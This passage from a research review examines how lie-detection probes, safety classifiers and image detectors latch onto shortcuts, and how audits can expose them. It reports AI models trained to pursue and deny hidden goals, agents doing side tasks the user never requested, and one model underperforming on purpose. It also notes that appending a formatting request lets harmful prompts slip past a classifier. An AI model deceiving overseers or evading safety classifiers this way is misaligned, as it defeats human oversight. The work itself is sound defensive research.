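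In the first test, each answer stayed with the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed the label. In the second, both answers followed the persona prompt. Three further tests set truth against one other property:

- Likelihood: a game that awards points for wrong answers makes the wrong answer the more likely one.
- Persona belief: the model plays a character who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves the answer open.
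- Instructions: the prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct answer in the wrong brackets, (13), with a wrong answer in the right ones, [11].

The table gives ROC-AUC scores for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones. The second row is the researchers' adaptation of the first, and the last row is their new probe.

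| Training examples | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
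| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Chat format plus instruction conflicts | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two probes that had seemed good scored below chance when both answers followed the persona prompt. Pasting an answer into a prompt that didn't produce it can't fully explain the drop, because the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt.

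The instruction test produced the worst failures. Most of the earlier probes almost always rated a wrong answer in the right brackets as more honest than a correct answer in the wrong brackets. The researchers suggest that models learn during training to be honest, so a dishonest reply also breaks a rule, and the probes detect the rule-breaking. But the test has only 400 short arithmetic answers, and the effect depends on the model. The DolusChat probe scored 0.032 on Llama but 0.989 on Gemma 3.

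Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer to their own probe's training data. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to every question and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as honest although it disobeys the instruction. The perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data with those conflicts in mind. The improvement on personas is more informative, because the training data contained no personas.

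The three properties probably don't cover every cue these probes respond to. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three conflict tests but only 0.171 when both answers were given under the persona prompt, so some other cue must have caused the low score.

### Falsehoods without deception

In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like AI misbehaviour, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) built test sets in which the model's responses look deceptive but the model isn't trying to fool anyone, so every flag from a lie detector is a false positive. In some, the model is sarcastic or plays a game of "wrong answers only". In others, it speaks as a medieval peasant or recites an invented excuse as an actor rehearsing a scene.

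They tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on honest and dishonest instructions and the other on role-play. Both probes flagged 87–100% of the examples of sarcasm, wrong answers, counterfactual statements and recitation. Both flagged fewer than 36% of the examples in which the model spoke as a visiting alien or paraphrased or translated a deceptive reply. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the examples and the instruction probe flagged 4%.

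The topic of lying alone can't explain these results, because the translation and recital sets both reuse lies from the original role-play data. Speaking in character probably matters more. The low rate for the alien may have a simpler explanation, since the sample reply correctly names Russia as the largest country. The test sets contain no real lies, so they show how often the probes raise false alarms at one threshold, but not whether real lies would score higher than these replies.

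The two studies also disagree about whether a probe should flag a persona's false beliefs. A probe that detected falsehood perfectly would do very well with the personas of von Klinski and colleagues, who want it to flag a medieval physician's false beliefs, but it would fail on the medieval peasant of Gupta and colleagues, whose false beliefs count as honest. Both choices are defensible, because a false medical claim can harm a user whatever the reason for it, while someone looking for a scheming model would want to ignore false statements made while playing a role. No probe can satisfy both studies, so before collecting any data, a developer has to decide whether to detect falsehood or dishonesty.

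### When two properties always agree

Jayabahu gives the name perfect aliasing to the case where two possible labels agree on every training example. In Jayabahu's experiment, a prompt tells a model that a flag is set to 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial. The first four rows below could be a training set:

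| Example | Asked by | True value | Answer the task calls for | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ally | 0 | 0 | K |
| 2 | Ally | 0 | 0 | L |
| 3 | Ally | 1 | 1 | K |
| 4 | Ally | 1 | 1 | L |
| Added | Rival | 1 | 0 | K |

A probe trained on the first four examples to predict the true value can't succeed by reading the letter, because each letter appears once with each value. But it could read either the true value or the answer the task requires, since those columns are identical. More questions from allies would not separate the two. The added example does, because a probe that reads the true value gives 1 and a probe that reads the required answer gives 0. The training set should also include a rival example with a true value of 0, because otherwise a probe could fit the data by giving 1 whenever a rival asks.

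Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave every rival a false answer. A probe trained only on allies' questions had a ROC-AUC of 0.006 for the true value on rivals' questions. Because the true and required answers to those questions were exact opposites, the probe scored 0.994 for the required answer, which it was reading almost perfectly. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it, and a probe trained on questions from both groups scored 1.000 for the true value.

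The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also states the flag's value, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. In a harder version, an instructed model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both speakers again reached 1.000 in the later layers, although that model deceived rivals less reliably.

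Aliasing doesn't determine which property a probe will learn. For two models that gave every rival the same answer regardless of the flag, the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true value. In another experiment, two probes for the same Llama model were both perfect on new questions from allies, so ordinary held-out tests would not have distinguished them, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same questions from rivals.

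### A larger and more varied training set

The most favourable evidence comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, including chats, negotiations, social-deduction games and agents that misreport the results of their tools. About 153,000 were training data. Each conversation is labelled by whether the model's last reply contains a falsehood that contradicts something established earlier in the conversation or, in some cases, common knowledge. This avoids judging intent, and the same labels work for any competent model.

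In most of the sources, a follow-up question asks about an earlier answer, and the conversations come in four equally common combinations:

| Earlier answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Falsehood |
| False | Yes | Falsehood |
| False | No | Honest |

Neither the word "Yes" nor the presence of an earlier lie predicts the label, so the probe has to relate the two. The researchers also removed conversations until length and number of messages no longer differed much between the classes. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

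The researchers then tested the probes on agents with a harmless main task. Some agents also had instructions to carry out a side task that the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". The probes' best ROC-AUC was 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of tasks. The best language models that monitored the agents' visible actions scored 0.977 and 0.976, and cost far more to run. On steps after Qwen3.5-397B had begun a side task, one probe's detection rate was 25–28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on Kimi K3, at a false positive rate of 1%.

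The comparison somewhat favours the probes. The agent's system prompt described the side task. The text monitors were not given this prompt, but the activations probably carry traces of it. Still, the ability to use information that never appears in the output is a real advantage of probes.

Three further tests used falsehoods that can't be identified from the conversation alone. Only one established the ground truth by eliciting the model's beliefs. The researchers asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times without pressure and kept the question if the answer never changed. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer, and counted the model's response as deceptive if it differed from its usual one. This left 197–601 questions per model. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the most flexible of the four probe designs scored close to 1.

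On every model except the smallest, all four designs scored at least 0.98 for political questions on which Chinese models often repeat official positions. The task was easier because the researchers had kept only answers that a judge model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

The last test used eight copies of Qwen3.6-27B that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe's task was to tell these false denials from true denials of other goals. It scored 0.904–0.997 on five copies, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on one. Asking the model whether it had been truthful, and measuring the probability it gave each reply, worked about as well, with a median score of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. So the probes picked up something relevant to lying here, but the model's output probabilities contained much of it too.

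### Separate probes for separate kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues doubt that one probe can detect all deception. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, forgery and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each pair. Across ten test sets, the standard probe averaged 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate data, averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797.

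The last figure overstates real performance because the researchers chose each winner by its score on the same data used to report it. To address this, they chose a probe on half of a test set and checked it on the other half, where it also came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated test sets for each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of 16. It was among the top three on only 8, which suggests that many of the probes detect something in common.

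The choice of training instructions can affect which answers a probe flags. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, told to protect the company, truthfully answered a question about known software faults. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about outright lies did not. The standard probe seems to have reacted to the model stepping out of its role, much like the probes that favored obedient wrong answers in the bracket test.

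Matching probes to threats makes sense for a developer who knows what to look for, such as a model concealing its abilities. It helps less against deception nobody has anticipated. Running all 16 probes at once could raise many false alarms. If each flagged a different 1% of honest replies, together they would flag 16%.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) also found that probes transferred poorly between kinds of lies. Logistic regression probes averaged 0.47 on four test sets, and more flexible designs did no better. Separate probes trained on part of each test set averaged 0.93. Some of that higher score could come from quirks of each set, as with the harmful-prompt probes that were nearly perfect on familiar collections.

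### Whether more data removes the confounds

More data removes a misleading cue only if it includes examples in which the cue and the label disagree. DolusChat has almost 130,000 replies, the largest training set among the eight earlier probes, yet on Llama the probe trained on it scored worst of all on the instruction test. Adding questions in which honesty required disobedience raised the score on the same test from 0.105 to 1.000 for a probe trained on simple statements about cities and Spanish words.

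The data Hollinsworth and colleagues collected follows this principle, so the four balanced combinations may have contributed as much to its success as its size did. Performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving up to the full training set, but each smaller sample drew equally from all 28 sources, so this improvement reflects only the effect of quantity.

Some differences between honest and false replies may also appear in many of the sources. Two versions of one model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote 47% of all the replies and most of the false ones produced under instructions that the researchers later removed. A probe could partly learn that model's style of lying, but this is unlikely to be the main cue, given the strong results on other models' behaviour.

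The test can also contain a confound. In the multiple-choice test, every answer that differed from the model's belief also followed the hint, so a probe that only detected agreement with the hint would have scored perfectly. Adding questions where the hint agrees with the model's belief would distinguish that probe from one that detects answers that differ from the belief, as the rival's question does in Jayabahu's game.

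The agent tests have a milder version of the problem, because only agents with a side task were given instructions about it. The researchers counted those agents' steps before the side task began as honest, which penalises a probe that only detects the instructions. But the honest class also includes every step by agents with no side task, and those steps could keep such a probe's overall score high. Comparing only steps from agents with a side task would be a stricter test.

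Larger and more varied data have probably removed several of the simple cues that misled earlier probes. Testing the new probes on the personas and the bracket test would check this more directly than another high average score.

### Labels for files and labels for beliefs

Researchers who study image detectors usually know each image's true label because they know how the file was made, even after they compress it or replace part of it with generated content. Even if people disagree about whether a heavily retouched photograph counts as fake, there is still a fact about how it was made.

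To label a statement a lie, researchers have to infer what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly states it, the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or the model needed it to do well in training. The third kind was a problem in the tests of hidden goals. One copy of Qwen had learned to do badly on mathematics questions on purpose, and the probe barely distinguished its false denials from true ones. The researchers argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal at the time. After they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but it treats a missed lie as a labelling error. Someone testing an image detector could not excuse a missed fake that way.

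Another copy promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. The probe detected its denials of this goal to those customers almost perfectly (ROC-AUC 0.997), but caught only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model plays a different character for free users, one who "believes" it has no such goal. Whether those denials are lies depends on whether the model's belief or the character's counts, and the two tests with medieval characters differ on the same point.

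Intent is even harder to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in a 2025 paper, summarised by Gupta and colleagues, that much behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflexive response to cues rather than a strategic choice. Gupta and colleagues also checked DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios whose developers reported 97.1% agreement with human judges. In 27 of them, at least one version of the prompt didn't give the model the fact it was supposed to misrepresent. In one, a client asks the model to present a donation certificate to the tax authority, but the prompt doesn't include the fact that the donation never happened. A model that vouches for the certificate says something false without any way of knowing it.

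## Which methods found the shortcuts, and what a safety audit could take from them

Finding a shortcut requires a reason to suspect that one exists, and then a test showing that the classifier's verdict depends on the cue. The table lists these two steps separately for ten classifiers. The last column shows whether the researchers had the cue in mind before testing.

| Classifier | Cue | What raised suspicion | What confirmed it | Guessed beforehand? |
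|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors trained on GenImage | JPEG compression | File formats of real and fake images | Saving uncompressed photographs as JPEGs | Yes |
| DIRE | Format of its difference images | File formats | Saving half of a set of fakes as JPEGs | Yes |
| ProGAN-trained detector | Colour | Image patches behind the top-ranked channels | Greyscale conversion | No |
| AIDE | JPEG compression | A standard set of image changes | The same changes | It was on a list |
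| Marketplace detector after its first repair | The researchers' own WebP conversion | A few dozen files tried by hand | Converting real photographs again | No |
| Harmful-prompt probes | Wording and sentence form | Failures on new collections | Harmless rewrites, then paraphrases | Only in general terms |
| ProtectAIv2 | "Ignore" and similar words | A false alarm and a plot of attention weights | Harmless sentences containing such words | Partly |
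| Prompt-injection probes | The surrounding conversation | The choice of harmless training examples | Clean twins of attacked conversations | Yes |
| Anthropic's bioweapons classifier | Formatting instructions | An SAE feature with a large weight | Adding such instructions to harmful prompts | No |
| Lie probes | Obedience to instructions | Differences between honest and dishonest prompts | Wrong answers that obeyed an instruction | Yes |

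In seven of the ten cases, the suspicion came from the files, the training examples or the classifier's outputs, not from inside the network. The confirming tests also needed no access to the network's internals. They all compared the classifier's outputs on chosen inputs with known labels.

Internal methods uncovered colour and formatting, two of the three cues that nobody had guessed. SAE features also led Smith and colleagues to the question marks in Alpaca. Internal methods therefore seem to help most when nobody has a guess. But there are very few cases to go on, and the marketplace researchers found their second shortcut just by trying files.

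The table probably makes dataset inspection look more effective than it is. Researchers publish only the shortcuts they find, so nobody knows how many each method missed, and a mismatch between JPEG and PNG is much easier to find than one in tone or subject.

### Searching text for unsuspected cues

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for unsuspected cues without looking inside the classifier. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with one label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then edits a pattern out of individual texts, and a second language model checks that the true label still applies. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the pattern counts as a cue the classifier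 uses.

They tried this on MNLI, a dataset in which a classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The odds of "contradiction" there are almost three times as high when the word "never" appears (odds ratio 2.86). Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied on six. On sentiment data, the classifier used none of the patterns. A correlation in the data is therefore only a reason to suspect that a classifier relies on it, and each classifier needs its own test.

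The researchers also used the patterns to repair the classifier on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. They used them to balance the data, then retrained the classifier's last layer on it. Accuracy in the worst-performing group then matched the 70.1% achieved by an earlier method that needed hand-labelled demographic groups.

A short program can look for a word or count sentences, but it can't easily recognise an academic tone, so the search would miss cues like that. By default, the edits also remove several patterns from a text at once, so an effect attributed to one pattern may come from another.

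### When a heatmap points to the cue

The best-known success of heatmaps is revealing that a horse classifier relied on a watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with an older kind of classifier on PASCAL VOC. Both were accurate. Heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but the lower left corner of some pictures for the older classifier. That corner contained a tag naming the picture's source, and nobody had noticed such tags among the collection's 9,963 images.

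The researchers then tested the cue directly. Cutting out the tag made the older classifier's score for "horse" much lower and hardly affected the deep network. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's output from "car" to "horse".

The tag suited heatmaps because, unlike compression marks, it was small, visible and usually in the same place.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar heatmaps automatically, a method they call SpRAy. This revealed a cue that nobody had guessed and that they had missed when they looked through the heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The deep network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges to make pictures square, which was mostly plain blue because of the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

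SpRAy compares maps by position, so it would split a watermark that moves around into several groups. Hinns and Martens instead average the importance of named parts of the picture. They put watermarks in random corners of zebra pictures, and the average importance was 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. But this method requires software that can find and name each part, so it doesn't help with cues that have no name.

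Heatmaps may also highlight a watermark just because it stands out. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark, since their ROC-AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it no longer indicated a dog.

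Yet with all three versions, the five attribution methods gave watermarked pixels about twice the average importance. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in this relative importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly balanced in training explained only 2–3%.

The networks trained without watermarks are weaker evidence for this argument, because adding watermarks worsened their results, so maps that highlighted the watermarks may have been right. The networks trained on balanced watermarks are stronger evidence, because watermarks barely affected their performance, but their maps highlighted the watermarks almost as strongly as the maps for networks that relied on them.

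This makes the highlighted corner weaker evidence than it seemed, but it doesn't overturn the horse result, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by cutting and pasting the tag. The two classifiers in that study also produced different maps for the same pictures, which the tag's prominence alone can't explain.

A heatmap can also miss a cue when the classifier is responding to something absent from the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a small patch in training images as a shortcut. When the classifier mislabelled a picture of a sheep without the patch, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. A detector that treats missing JPEG marks as a sign of generation poses the same problem, because a heatmap can't show that something is missing.

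### Whether people notice cues they don't suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in three tasks: estimating age from hand X-rays, grading knee arthritis and recognising dog breeds. The cue was a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it appeared in only one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10% to that class.

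They then compared each model's heatmaps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for one simple method, which maps how sensitive the score is to each pixel:

| Task | Models that used the tag | Normal models |
|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 |
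| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Someone who saw only the maps would often have suspected the normal models too. None of the methods reliably showed that a model relied on the blurred background, the shortcut closest to a compression cue.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. For models that used a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with heatmaps, even among people who had been warned about possible shortcuts. Heatmaps made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the model.

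The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received both a warning and the results of a concept test. This test measures how strongly a model's output responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, so someone has to think of the concept first.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. They trained 200 models on pictures of simple shapes, 100 with a planted cue and 100 without, and trained a separate classifier to use the heatmaps to tell which group a model belonged to. On models it had not seen, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture. Accuracy was higher, at 80–89%, when it used lists of the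 training images that most influenced a prediction instead of heatmaps.

This partly answers Adebayo and colleagues, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to find an unknown cue. The classifier learned from 140 models whose builders knew the cue and which models used it. An auditor usually has one model and no such examples.

### What is different about safety classifiers

Rewriting a prompt, unlike re-encoding a photograph, can change its true label or make it read unnaturally. Ravuru and Srivastava reduce this problem by having one language model edit the prompt and another check the edit, repeating until the edit passes. The checking model may still miss some of the same things the classifier misses, so people should review a sample of the original prompts alongside their edits.

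The right label may also be in dispute, as it was for the lie probes. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) points out that what counts as a safe prompt can depend on law, culture and an organisation's own rules. An auditor therefore needs a written policy before creating any pairs. The auditor should also set aside pairs whose labels reviewers disagree on, because a changed score on a disputed prompt may only mean that the prompt was borderline.

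Users also adapt. A cue that pushes scores towards "harmful" mostly causes false alarms, but an attacker can add one that pushes them towards "harmless" to every request, so its frequency in ordinary traffic is a poor measure of the risk. Suppose a classifier catches 88% of harmful requests without a formatting instruction, but only 46% of those with one. If 2% of harmful requests include the instruction, overall recall is still 87.2%, and a routine test would probably miss the problem.

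Outside auditors may have neither the classifier's weights nor its training data. Sometimes they can see only whether a request went through, and a refusal could come from the language model instead of the classifier. In that case, they also can't measure score shifts that don't cross the threshold, so they need many more pairs to detect a modest effect.

### An audit in five steps

The methods that worked in the earlier cases can be combined as follows:

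1. List how the developer collected each class. For every source, record who or what wrote the examples, how long they are, how they are formatted, how many are questions and who labelled them. Any difference between the harmful and harmless examples is a possible cue.
2. Train a baseline on surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and word counts. If the baseline does almost as well as the classifier, as one did for prompt injection, the test set is too easy to show that the classifier recognises harm.
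3. Run matched pairs for each possible cue, in both classes. Include a control edit of about the same size that leaves the cue alone.
4. Rank the classifier's internal features, read the inputs that activate the top ones, and switch those features off. Compare the effect with that of switching off random features from the same layers. Any new cue goes back to step 3.
5. After a repair, retest on data that the repair didn't touch. The marketplace detector's first repair failed this check.

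Step 3 might look like this for a suspected formatting cue. The numbers are invented. An auditor takes 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and makes two extra copies of each. One copy asks for the answer in the style of an academic essay, and the other contains an unrelated sentence of the same length. The table shows how many prompts the classifier flags:

| Prompts | Unchanged | Formatting request added | Unrelated sentence added |
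|---|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful | 176 | 92 | 168 |
| 200 harmless | 14 | 5 | 13 |

The formatting request lowers recall from 88% to 46%, a drop of 42 percentage points. The unrelated sentence lowers it by 4 points, so about 38 points are due to something specific to the formatting request. False alarms also fall, which suggests the classifier has learned to treat such requests as a sign that the text is harmless.

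To judge how precise the drop is, the auditor counts changed verdicts. Suppose that 90 harmful prompts go from flagged to unflagged and 6 go the other way. With b = 90, c = 6 and n = 200, the drop is (b − c)/n = 0.42, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(96 − 35.3) / 200 ≈ 0.039.

The 95% interval is roughly 34 to 50 points. Two hundred pairs are plenty to detect an effect this large, but a cue that changed only a few verdicts would require more.

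The result would still not show which part of the request matters. It could be the word "essay", the polite phrasing or the academic setting, and testing each one separately would require more pairs.

### What developers have published

Developers have published more about how much harm their classifiers catch than about the cues the classifiers use. Anthropic's preliminary study of the formatting feature comes closest to a full audit, but it examined an experimental classifier.

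Kramár and colleagues' comparison of short and long prompts is a useful out-of-distribution test, though length is the only property it covers. Alfano and colleagues' recall figure doesn't show which cues their probe used. A language model labelled their data, so the probe could have learned that model's mistakes.

The formatting test would also be worth repeating on the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues trained, because they too learned from synthetic prompts.

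Outside researchers, such as Li and Liu and later Shire and Kim, have done much of the published testing of guards that anyone can download. Developers could make similar checks easier without releasing their training data by publishing the classifier's score next to that of a baseline that uses only surface features.

### Audit tools tested on language models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared audit tools on a larger scale, although on language models rather than safety classifiers. The researchers trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All were also trained not to admit it.

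An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows how often it succeeded with ordinary chat alone and with various tools added:

| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
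| Many generated openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed control over only the model's input, and used a second language model to generate varied prompts. The same three techniques helped no more than ordinary chat when the agent had to write its own inputs. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little overall.

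SAEs did help in one case. Some models were sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, after seeing features related to AI governance. Two of the prompting tools did even better, with 15 of 16.

An agent could also fail to use good evidence that a tool revealed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might make better use of such evidence.

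These rankings may not carry over to classifiers. A probe that only returns a score can't continue a text or write a user's message, so the most successful tools have no direct equivalent. The hidden behaviours were also planted deliberately, whereas a classifier learns its shortcuts by accident. Still, the success of generated prompts suggests that an auditor should try a wide variety of inputs before looking inside the network.

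The training method mattered as much as the tool. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An audit method that works on one set of test models could therefore fail on another.

### Guards that explain their own verdicts

Some safety classifiers explain each verdict in writing, which looks like an easier way to learn what they use. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that reaches its verdict without writing out any reasoning. A second, smaller model then writes an explanation from the conversation and the guard's internal states. A language model judge accepted 86.45% of the explanations for one size of guard and 87.73% for a larger one.

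The researchers also trained an explainer that received only the conversation and no information about what had happened inside the guard. The judge still accepted 83.75% of its explanations. These explanations are therefore acceptable mostly because they give a sensible reason for the label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation's usefulness to a reviewer doesn't show that it reflects the cause of the verdict, and they include an example of a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict.

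Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained a guard to reproduce another model's written reasoning. They also replaced the guard's internal reasoning states with states from other prompts, to test whether these states affect its verdicts. States from prompts with the opposite label generally lowered the guard's confidence in the correct answer, so the states do matter. But this doesn't show that the guard's written reasoning describes them accurately, because the guard learned to reproduce the other model's words.

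The guard by Islam and Surdeanu marks the words that supposedly justify its verdict. It learned to do this from GPT-4o-mini's labels of which words made each prompt safe or unsafe. Separate parts of the network give the verdict and mark the words, so the guard could mark "bomb" while its verdict depended on sentence form. The image network similarly learned to find visible flaws without basing its verdict on them.

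Islam and Surdeanu report that a faithfulness evaluation supported their guard's explanations. An auditor could check this by deleting the marked words from some prompts, deleting the same number of other words from copies of those prompts, and comparing how much the scores change. For written explanations, the auditor could add a formatting request, as in the formatting example. If the verdict changes and the explanation doesn't mention formatting, the explanation has left out a factor that affected the verdict.
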